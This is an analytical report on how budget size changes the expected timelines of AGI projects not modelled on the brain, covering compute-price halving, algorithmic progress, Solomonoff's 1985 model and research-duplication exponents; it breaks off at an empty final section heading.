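# How Research Budgets Affect the Timelines of AGI Projects Not Modelled on the Brain

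## Which AGI projects are not modelled on the brain, and what their money buys

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers have tried to build it, under various names, since the 1950s, on budgets ranging from a few salaries to billions of dollars a year. More money speeds up a project a great deal, and fairly predictably, if its researchers know what to build and lack only computers. Money also helps researchers who are still working out what to build, but nobody can say beforehand how long their search will take.

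A date for AGI means little without a test for whether it has arrived, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too, but neither gave a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews proposed tests from Alan Turing's imitation game onward and finds none that is generally accepted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* collects opposing views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that AGI came with the first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the companies took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first.

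### Copying a brain or designing something else

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented The Uncertain Future, a web tool that turned a visitor's guesses about hardware, neuroscience and possible catastrophes into a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI. The tool divides such AI into "neuromorphic" and "non-neuromorphic". This division is still useful, but plainer names would be clearer, because "neuromorphic" now usually means brain-like computing that saves electricity, as it does in *Neuromorphic computing* (Dickman, 2025).

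A brain-copying project tries to reproduce the brain in detail and run it as software. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the programmers on such a project would not need to understand how the result works. A project not modelled on the brain bases its design on a theory of intelligence, hand-built structures, or general methods of learning.

The tool is inconsistent about what counts as non-neuromorphic AI. The question that visitors answered includes AI whose makers reverse-engineer the brain "at some broad level", while the narrower definition in the *Frequently Asked Questions* requires a theory of intelligence as the guide and no copying of the brain's architecture. An example from *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, helps show the difference between copying the brain and drawing on it for ideas. Some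 circuits in the nervous system send a wave of activity around a loop. A brain-copying project would simulate, say, thirty neurons and all their connections, while somebody who understood what the circuit does would write one line of code for a sine wave. Both approaches take the idea from biology, but only the simulation copies the circuit, and the line of code needs far less calculation.

Language models are not modelled on the brain in this sense. Their artificial neurons, which are simple arithmetic units, were originally inspired by real neurons, but nobody who trains a language model is trying to reproduce a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language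 model trained on one person's diary. The model would imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

A report on budgets should include language models, because these projects have by far the largest ones. A stricter definition would count only projects guided by a theory of intelligence. That is defensible, but it would exclude language models, which came from general learning methods applied at great scale. It would leave only symbolic designs, which work with explicit facts and rules, and hybrids that combine such rules with learning.

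### Why a budget acts differently on the two kinds

A project that copies the brain has a working example, and its members can list the tasks involved. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* names two: scanning, or reading out which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and "functionalization", or learning the rules by which neurons compute. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,500 in the original wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* and at roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so at the zebrafish price the map alone would cost more than $8 trillion. The actual cost would differ because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, but funders can at least estimate it and track how the estimate falls.

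The project can also estimate its compute threshold, the least compute (calculation, counted in arithmetic operations) with which a given design would reach AGI. These estimates are unreliable. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gathers published estimates of the calculating speed that would match a brain, which range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation gave 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for the three levels of detail that their workshop participants thought most plausible, a ten-million-fold range. Nobody knows which biological details a copy needs, a question that Zanichelli and colleagues call central and unresolved. A project that assumes a level of detail can still estimate how much compute it needs and what that would cost.

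A project that doesn't copy the brain has no such number until it has a design. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) describe this as the difference between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that can be done with enough effort and resources, and project managers can often estimate its length quite well. Insight needs an idea that nobody has had yet. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when they wrote, and ask how anyone could predict the year of its proof. They count brain emulation among the few routes to AI for which someone has argued convincingly that grind is enough. They add that the distinction is one of degree, which seems right, given how much brain emulation projects still have to find out.

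Byrnes considers an extreme case in which human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm that is quite unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has found yet. Byrnes adopts these assumptions for the argument and does not fully believe them. Training the system might then plausibly cost less than $10 million, which many companies could have spent years ago. They have not done so because they do not have the algorithm. In this case, a bigger computing budget would not bring AGI closer. A bigger research budget might, if having more people look for the algorithm means finding it sooner, but that needs separate evidence.

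### Where money enters The Uncertain Future

The tool has this asymmetry built into it. For brain-copying AI, its technical notes in *A5 Math* multiply the probabilities of three conditions: that AI is possible in principle, that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware, and that neuroscience has advanced far enough. Money is an explicit input to the hardware condition. Visitors set it themselves, with some help from *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects*, which offers four scenarios for the sum a leading project could spend on computers:

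| Scenario | Money for computers |
|---|---|
| Funders ignore general intelligence | $1 million or less |
| Neuroscientists stay sceptical of brain simulation | about $10 million |
| A wealthy individual pays | about $30 million |
| Governments spend as much as on the Human Genome Project ($3 billion in all) | about $500 million |

The largest of these sums was plausible. In 2013 the European Union announced one billion euros for the Human Brain Project, according to *Prediction is difficult, especially about the future*, though that money had to cover much more than computers.

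*A6 Math* gives no such breakdown for AI not copied from the brain. The visitor instead drew a curve over the years after 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. The curve was lognormal (a bell curve over the logarithm of the number of years), which gave it a long tail of late dates. The tool offered remarks by well-known thinkers as guidance, each with a ready-made curve. The midpoints of those curves, calculated from the tool's settings, run from about 2020 for one remark by the roboticist Hans Moravec to about 2150 for John McCarthy. McCarthy, who helped found the field, thought that human-level AI needed fundamental new concepts and might take five years or five hundred. None of the remarks mentions a budget.

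A visitor who expected generous funding could draw an earlier curve, so it would be unfair to conclude that the designers thought money irrelevant. But the visitor could not change the funding and see the date move.

The tool does include research effort at a later stage, where cleverer researchers can make AI arrive sooner. *A9 Math* starts from a fixed base of 100,000 researchers and counts "research years", which pass faster as biotechnology raises people's abilities. The tool has no option for hiring more people at ordinary salaries, which is the obvious use of a larger budget.

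### What money buys

An AGI project can spend its money on people, on compute, on data or knowledge, and on staying alive.

The unit of labour is the researcher-year, meaning one researcher working for one year. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten men work for two months, or about 1.7 researcher-years. They expected a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues judge the plan sensible for its time but its forecast wildly wrong. Without a finished design to base an estimate on, even these very able people could not tell whether the job needed two researcher-years or two million.

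Compute is easier to price. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*, took about 10^23 operations to train over 14 days. Byrnes cites an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI timelines, that ten times as much compute would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Budgets have since grown much larger. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), an article on a site for investors, pieces together public reports about the AI company Anthropic, including one of a contract for compute at $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, the $500 million in the last row of the table would pay for about twelve days of compute.

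Data and knowledge can also be expensive. Language-model companies pay to gather and clean text, and the makers of Cyc, a symbolic project that began in 1984, paid people to enter common-sense facts by hand.

The last thing the money buys is survival, which is easy to overlook because it produces no visible result. In the 1990s funders and colleagues had little patience with research on general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who kept at it, told Musser that people who talked of building thinking machines were considered nutcases. A steady project, one that runs for decades on a small and roughly constant budget, spends much of its money on staying in operation until a good idea turns up.

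Money spent on researchers can't also be spent on training runs. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, everything included, $10 million buys either 50 researcher-years or one training run ten times the size of AlphaStar's at 2019 prices. The 50 researcher-years can be five people for ten years or fifty people for one. *A9 Math* treats such splits as equal, so that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. If that were true, halving a research budget would exactly double the time. This assumption is convenient but probably false, since fifty people who start on the same day will duplicate some of each other's work, and some ideas depend on earlier ones.

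Spillover is the progress a project gets free from other people's published work, tools and models. Byrnes points out that neural networks took about seven years to get from a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion parameters, in 2019. He suggests that a quite different kind of algorithm might take only three to six, because the chip servers, the experience of running calculations in parallel and the habit of spending millions on one model already exist. On that guess, spillover would save a project using such an algorithm one to four years. Small projects have the most to gain from spillover, relative to what they could do alone.

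### The field's date and a project's date

The overall question in The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* is "When will human-level AI be invented?" The answer is a date for the whole field, regardless of who does the inventing. Similarly, the tool's plain-language summary, *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, says that "someone" will build brain-copying AI, given the hardware and the knowledge. A person who runs or funds one project usually wants to know instead when that project will reach human-level AI.

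The field reaches AGI when its first project does, and most projects will get there later or never. *A6 Math* gives a simple example. If there is a 20% chance that brain-copying AI exists by some year and a 40% chance that AI not modelled on the brain does, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one exists is 20% + 40% − 8%, or 52%. The 8% is the chance that both exist, which would otherwise be counted twice.

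The same reasoning works for single projects. If twenty independent projects each have an invented 5% chance of reaching AGI by a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If a donor doubles one project's chance to 10%, the field's chance rises only to 66%. If that project loses its funding and closes instead, the field's chance falls to 62%. A forecast for the field is therefore little help in deciding whether to fund a particular small project, and one small project's troubles should barely change the forecast.

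Real projects are not independent. They read the same papers, and if they all lack the same idea, they will all be stuck, which makes the 64% too high. Spillover also links them, since one group's published discovery can save another group years. If a small team reaches AGI by adapting another group's published system, its own budget explains little of the timing.

Another difference is that a single project can run out of money, whereas the field as a whole is unlikely to. If a team needs forty more years at its present pace and has money for ten, the useful figure is the chance that it finishes before it closes, rather than an average completion date. A larger budget can raise that chance by speeding up the work or by letting the project run longer.

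## When computing power is the limit: a smaller budget adds years

The effect of money on a project's timeline is easiest to calculate when the researchers have a design that would work and only lack the computers to run it. *A5 Math* sets out the inequality that The Uncertain Future uses for this case. The project has enough hardware once V1 × V2 exceeds V3, where V1 is the computing power a dollar buys in a given year, V2 is the money the best-funded project can spend on computers, and V3 is the computing power the AI needs.

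The inequality applies to any design with a fixed compute threshold, although its designers had brain-copying AI in mind, because V3 is just an amount of compute. One such design is a language model that would reach AGI after a training run of a certain size. A simulated brain has to run fast enough, so its threshold is a number of operations per second, while a system that learns also needs a total number of operations for its training. Both get cheaper as chips improve. Replacing the best-funded project's budget with another project's gives the date at which the other project could afford the hardware.

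Dividing both sides by V2 gives V1 > V3/V2. V3/V2 is the tool's "efficiency threshold", the amount of compute a dollar must buy before the project can go ahead. A project with a tenth of the money has to wait until a dollar buys ten times as much compute.

### The delay rule

Call the time in which the price of compute halves D, the price halving time. If a dollar buys x operations today, it will buy x × 2^(t/D) after t years. A project with budget B and compute threshold T has enough hardware when B × x × 2^(t/D) = T, so it has to wait t = D × log2(T/Bx) years. Dividing the budget by k adds a fixed amount to this:

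delay = D × log2(k)

Here log2(k) is the number of halvings in price that make compute k times cheaper. The delay doesn't depend on T, so two people who disagree by decades about the threshold can still agree on how far apart a project with a large budget and one with a small budget will finish. The delay doesn't depend on the starting budget either, so a cut from $1 billion to $100 million adds as many years as a cut from $1 million to $100,000.

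The best current figure for D comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. It divided the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip, on sale since 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, or roughly five doublings in nine years. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets and prices for the chip alone, so real projects get less for their money, but that matters little to the delay rule if the shortfall stays about the same from year to year.

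With D = 1.7, a project with a budget ten times smaller reaches AGI 5.6 years later. The delay is 11.3 years for a budget a hundred times smaller and 16.9 years for one a thousand times smaller. Across Epoch AI's range for D, the thousandfold delay is between 14 and 23 years. The smallest and largest budgets in *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* are $1 million and $500 million, and under this rule projects with those budgets would reach AGI about 15 years apart.

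The rule compares fixed sums. If a smaller project has a steady income and can save it, its delay is somewhat shorter than the rule predicts, because its fund grows while prices fall. For example, if a large project has to save for five years to pay for its one big run, a project with a tenth of the income would have to save for about 9.2 years, a delay of 4.2 years instead of 5.6. Few projects can save all their income, though, since they have to pay their researchers in the meantime.

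### Better methods shorten the wait

Algorithmic progress also lowers the cost of a fixed result, because researchers find ways to reach it with less compute. If chips improve by a factor of 1.5 each year and methods improve by a factor of *a*, the money needed falls by a factor of 1.5 × *a* each year. The same rule then applies with a shorter halving time.

The value of *a* is poorly known. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that agree closely, with the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months (a factor of roughly three or four a year). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets very different results by looking for later models that match an earlier model's abilities with less training compute. The yearly savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but there are so few cases that the researchers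 call the method quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the literature and estimates about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Ho also concedes that a critic, Parker Whitfill, may have shown one of Ho's earlier estimates to be up to nine times too fast.

The lowest and highest estimates differ because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6× a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed, which leaves out much of the benefit of better data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed halves about every two months.

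| What gets cheaper | Cost of a fixed result halves every | Budget 10 times smaller | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.7 years | 5.6 years | 11.3 years | 16.9 years |
| Chips, and methods at 1.6× a year | 9.5 months | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Chips, and methods at 3× a year | 5.5 months | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Chips, and methods at 10× a year | 3.1 months | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
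| Chips, and methods at 60× a year | 1.8 months | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |

Which row applies to a group depends on what it is trying to do. The lower rows look very good for poorly funded projects. If methods really improve tenfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's money is only two and a half years behind.

The fastest rates measure how quickly others catch up with an ability that some model already has, using less compute. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from the existing language model BERT and kept 97% of its abilities for about 3% of the original training compute. Distillation can't explain all of the gains, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress. Even so, a project that hopes to reach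 AGI first should not count on a rate that depends partly on somebody else having got there already.

There is another reason to doubt that waiting saves so much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including others from the literature, the total reduction for small models was still less than a factor of 100, or at most about 1.5× a year.

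Most of the missing gain appeared to come from improvements that save more at larger scale. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, this switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the gain the team could explain (on a logarithmic scale). This is a long extrapolation because, as Ho points out, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the conclusions reach to 10^23.

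If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparently steady yearly progress comes from applying two inventions at ever larger scale. A project waiting to afford one fixed training run benefits from those inventions only once, however long it waits, so its delay is probably closer to the second row of the table than to the fourth. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic progress has helped builders with a lot of compute more than small ones.

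All of this also assumes the project can use the improvements. A group working on a symbolic design gets little from better transformer training, so it stays in the top row unless it improves its own methods.

### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff published a budget model of this kind decades earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He asked what would happen once a machine could do the work of a computer scientist. People could then buy more such machines, and the machines would help make computers cheaper.

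Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community set to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI computers. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

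d ln x/dt = Ac

In the first, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows faster the larger the community is. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing power halves every four years with humans alone (c = 1), so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

To combine the equations, differentiate the first, which gives d²c/dt² = R × dx/dt. By the second equation dx/dt = Acx, and Rx is dc/dt, so d²c/dt² = Ac × dc/dt. Integrating from the start, where c = 1 and dc/dt = R, gives

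dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The growth rate of c rises with the square of c, so c becomes infinite after a finite time, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He took this to mean that the equations stop being valid shortly before that point. Direct integration shows that his printed times are all about a tenth of a year too long, but this doesn't affect his argument. The same integration also gives times for smaller budgets.

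| R | Printed time to the infinity point | Time by direct integration | Years added by the tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years | |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years | 10.4 |
| 0.001 | | 33.91 years | 12.5 |
| 0.0001 | | 47.06 years | 13.1 |

The last column approaches 13.3 years, which is the delay rule's result for a tenfold cut with D = 4. When R is small, the money at first buys almost no machines. The community stays near 1 and prices keep halving every four years until compute is cheap enough for even a small budget to buy a sizeable artificial community. A tenfold cut postpones that moment by 13.3 years. When R is large, the machines speed up the fall in prices almost from the beginning, so a cut causes a shorter delay.

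Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring this down to about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would give R = 0.1 and an infinity point around 2036. Spending $1 million a year instead would postpone it to about 2046.

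Actual spending has gone far beyond this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the compute spending of one company, Anthropic, at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. In Solomonoff's model that would be R = 400, and the infinity point would follow in about three months. Chip prices have not collapsed, most likely because the model assumes that anyone who buys a brain's worth of computing power gets a working computer scientist with it.

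He knew this needed a design first, and he covered the design separately in a list of milestones. Milestone A was the Dartmouth meeting of 1956.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's timing | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 | 1986 to 2035 |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991 to 2045 |
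| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991 to 2045 |
| E: near-human problem solving in chosen fields | "a few years" after C and D | 2001 to 2055 |
| F: the capacity of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E | 2011 to 2065 |
| G: many times that capacity | about 11 years after F | 2022 to 2076 |

The calendar dates come from a later transcriber of the essay, who read "a few years" as ten, and the ranges are so wide that the forecast could hardly miss. The order of the milestones is a better test, and Solomonoff got it wrong. He called the general theory "the most critical bottleneck" and thought it would most likely take 25 years. That period ended in 2010, and the field still has no theory that it accepts. Language models reached Milestone D anyway, by learning from enormous amounts of text. Solomonoff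 did say that learning would be essential for English, because no programmer could write down all its nuances. Milestone E has arrived in mathematics, where Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a record score for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Milestone C has at least begun. Contributors to the code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed a very large piece of work on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of help from AI.

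His four-year halving time was also too long for recent AI chips. With D = 4, a thousandfold smaller budget adds 40 years, compared with 17 at the current rate.

### When the rule fails

The delay rule holds only while computing prices keep falling. In *A5 Math*, computing power per dollar rises towards a ceiling and levels off at a date the visitor chooses. A project whose efficiency threshold lies above the ceiling never gets enough hardware. Suppose a large project can just afford its threshold today, and the price of compute halves six more times, to 1/64 of today's price, then stops falling. A project with a fiftieth of the money reaches its threshold about ten years later. One with a hundredth never does, unless it raises more money or finds a way to need less compute.

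Even without a ceiling, prices fall unevenly, so D only makes sense as an average over many years. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Applying the rule during the slow period would have suggested that a tenfold smaller budget adds 40 years.

Small projects mostly rent their chips, and for them 2026 was worse than the purchase prices suggest. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, when a chip that old should have been getting cheaper. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that renting one cost more than it had several years earlier, because demand had grown faster than efficiency. Chips were also hard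 to get. Large AI companies had reserved big blocks of them for four or five years, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 chips of the H100's generation had none left.

By the end of the year, the evidence on chip rents was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief of December 4, reports that the newer B200 chip cost 28% more to rent by the hour in November than in May. Both can be true if rents rose over the summer and only recently started to fall. A year or two of high rents adds about that much to a small project's wait, but only a lasting change would overturn the rule.

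Rich projects can also get more compute for each dollar. Google has its own chips made and pays little more than they cost to make. By Epoch AI's figures, at the end of 2025 a dollar spent this way on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. For a project that has to buy from Nvidia, this adds 2.3 years to the delay from its smaller budget.

An unknown threshold makes the dates of two projects very uncertain, but it doesn't change the gap between them as long as neither can afford the hardware yet. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest threshold for a brain copy is ten million times their lowest. At the current D, the highest becomes affordable about 40 years after the lowest, whereas the whole range of budgets in The Uncertain Future makes a difference of only 15 years. A better estimate of the threshold would therefore help a forecaster more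 than knowing the project's budget.

The threshold may also be so low that both projects could already pay for it, as in Byrnes's case of an undiscovered learning algorithm, and then a larger hardware budget saves no time. A project needs both the hardware and the knowledge, so it has to wait for whichever comes later. Suppose a large project can afford its hardware in 2030 and a small one in 2036. They finish two years apart if another group publishes the missing idea in 2034, and at the same time if the idea comes in 2040. So when the design is public, the delay rule sets an upper limit on the delay that a smaller hardware budget should cause while prices keep falling. It sets no such limit when each project has to find the design for itself, since a larger budget also pays for more researchers and experiments.

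### Falling behind rivals that spend more each year

The Uncertain Future keeps the budget constant, which suits a steady project but not the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training the largest models has been growing 3.5× a year and the compute used 5× a year. A project that spends the same amount every year gains compute only from better chips, about 1.5× a year.

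The ratio k therefore grows by a factor of 3.5 every year. Each year adds 1.7 × log2(3.5), or about three years, to the time the steady project needs to match the leader's latest training run through better chips alone. A group that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget is 5.6 years behind. Three years later, it has about 1/430 of the leader's budget and is 15 years behind, even though better chips let it buy more compute each year.

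If the compute threshold is fixed, the leader's extra spending does not delay the steady project. Suppose the leader reaches the threshold at the end of those three years. The steady project reaches it 15 years later, 18 years from the start. If the leader had kept its budget at ten times the steady project's, it would have needed about 12 years, and the steady project would still have needed 18. The leader's extra spending therefore brought forward the date when the first project reaches the threshold by about nine years.

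This holds only if the two projects do not affect each other, but they do. The large companies' demand helped push up the price of renting compute in early 2026, which delays every project that rents it. The methods and models these companies publish have the opposite effect, because they reduce the compute a small project needs.

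## When ideas are the limit: a smaller budget multiplies years

The delay rule assumes somebody already knows what to build. In most projects, nobody does, and the money is spent on researchers who are trying to find out. In that case a smaller budget multiplies the length of the search, whereas under the delay rule it would only add a fixed number of years.

### The simplest model

Suppose that AGI needs a fixed total of effective research, E, and that a project puts in the same effort R every year, counted in researcher-years. If twice as many researchers always made twice as much progress, the project would finish after E/R years. They usually make less, because some of them repeat each other's work. Economists allow for this by assuming that a year's effort of R yields R^λ of effective research, where λ is the duplication exponent. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. At λ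 = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort. The project finishes after

T = E / R^λ

years. A budget k times smaller pays for R/k of effort, so the search takes k^λ times as long. With a hundredth of the budget, that is 100 times as long at λ = 1, 10 times at λ = 0.5 and about 3.2 times at λ = 0.25.

How many years this means depends on how long the large project needs, but that time makes no difference under the delay rule. The last column adds the 11.3 years that a project with a hundredth of the money must wait for cheaper chips.

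| Large project takes | Small project, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 | Delay rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 years | 10 years | 3.2 years | 12.3 years |
| 5 years | 500 years | 50 years | 16 years | 16.3 years |
| 20 years | 2,000 years | 200 years | 63 years | 31.3 years |

For a short search with a lot of duplication, a lack of ideas can delay a small project less than a lack of chips. For a long search, a lack of ideas nearly always causes the longer delay. At λ = 0.5, the small project loses more than 11.3 years if the large project's search lasts longer than about 15 months.

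By the same arithmetic, the small project spends less in total when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, it spends a hundredth as much per year as the large project for ten times as long, so it reaches AGI for a tenth of the total money. At λ = 0.25, it spends about 3% of the large project's total. A crash programme spends the extra money to finish early. The two projects spend the same total only at λ = 1, which The Uncertain Future assumes when it treats all splits of researcher-years as equal.

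The k^λ rule assumes constant budgets, so a smaller budget multiplies the years needed only if it stays small. If both projects double their budgets every year, the small one takes 6.6 years to grow a hundredfold and reach the large one's starting budget. From then on, its budget grows as the large project's did, and it has already done a little research. It therefore finishes at most 6.6 years after the large project, whatever λ is.

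### How much do researchers duplicate each other?

Few measurements of λ exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general, which it calls conservative. At that value, a hundred times the research effort would speed up progress about thirtyfold. The paper also reports an argument by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that around half of the apparent duplication is really a fall in researchers' average ability, because the ablest people become researchers first and each expansion brings in less able people. If they are right, a small project that recruits exceptional people would lose less time than you would expect from its budget.

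The best measurement for software comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared its efficiency with the number of tests its developers' testing system completed each day, and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, cutting effort to a hundredth makes the work take about six times as long. But effort here is measured in tests, so the estimate applies more to running fewer experiments than to employing fewer people.

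For most other fields, the data are not enough to determine λ. In the United States, research effort and productivity rose so closely together after 1948 that Erdil and colleagues calculate 67 years of figures carry about as much information on λ as three independent observations would. Their best fit is 1.33, but the data are also compatible with research effort having no effect. For computer vision, they had a single figure for overall progress, and their 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6. Modellers still have to choose a value. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another.

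All these figures describe whole fields or economies. λ may be higher inside one project, because a manager can stop two employees from doing the same work, while rival groups can't coordinate this way. A guess between 0.4 and 1 seems reasonable, which means a project with a hundredth of the budget would take 6 to 100 times as long.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Growth economists write this into the model with a second exponent, β. In the version that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, technology at level A improves at the rate

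dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant and β is above zero. Integrating this gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (the sum of R^λ over time)

where A₀ is the starting level. To reach any chosen level, then, a project has to accumulate a fixed total of R^λ. That total is the E of the simplest model, so the k^λ rule still holds. Harder ideas make E larger for everybody. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much effective research as the one before, which is 1.4 times as much for Stockfish, where Erdil and colleagues put β at 0.48. For the productivity of the US economy they cite an estimate of 3.1, and there each doubling takes nearly nine times as much.

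Harder ideas delay a small project by more years than a large one. If they lengthen a large project's search from 5 years to 20, they lengthen the small project's search at λ = 0.5 from 50 years to 200.

How far a small project lags behind a large one after the same number of years depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. Once both projects have improved a great deal on the starting level, the large project's A is about k^(λ/β) times the small one's. With the Stockfish figures, a team with a hundredth of the effort would have a program about 44 times less efficient, but it would need only six times as long to reach the same level.

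Most published estimates give only this ratio, because research effort and results have both grown roughly exponentially, and only the ratio of the growth rates can be estimated from two such curves. Returns of 1, for example, are consistent with λ and β both being 0.25 or both being 1. A project with a hundredth of the budget takes 3.2 times as long in the first case and 100 times as long in the second. These estimates are therefore less useful than they appear for predicting when a small project will finish.

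Returns to research have also attracted a lot of attention because, if AI systems take over the research, returns above 1 could make progress speed up by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the returns at about 1, since AI methods have improved roughly threefold each year and the effort spent on them has grown at about the same rate. Tadepalli's comparison of earlier work includes an estimate for language models by Ho and Whitfill, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

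| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
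| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running finished AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training AI models | about 1 | |

The table's estimates are uncertain. Except for chess, each of Erdil and colleagues' estimates rests on a single figure for progress over several years and a count of people who published papers. Cunningham and colleagues divide one growth rate by another. When Erdil and colleagues tried that shortcut on Stockfish, they got 2.4, almost three times their careful estimate. The result also depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. If effort triples each year, progress of 1.5× a year implies returns of 0.4, while progress of 10× a year implies 2.1. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments more than further estimates of this kind.

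### When the ideas come from outside

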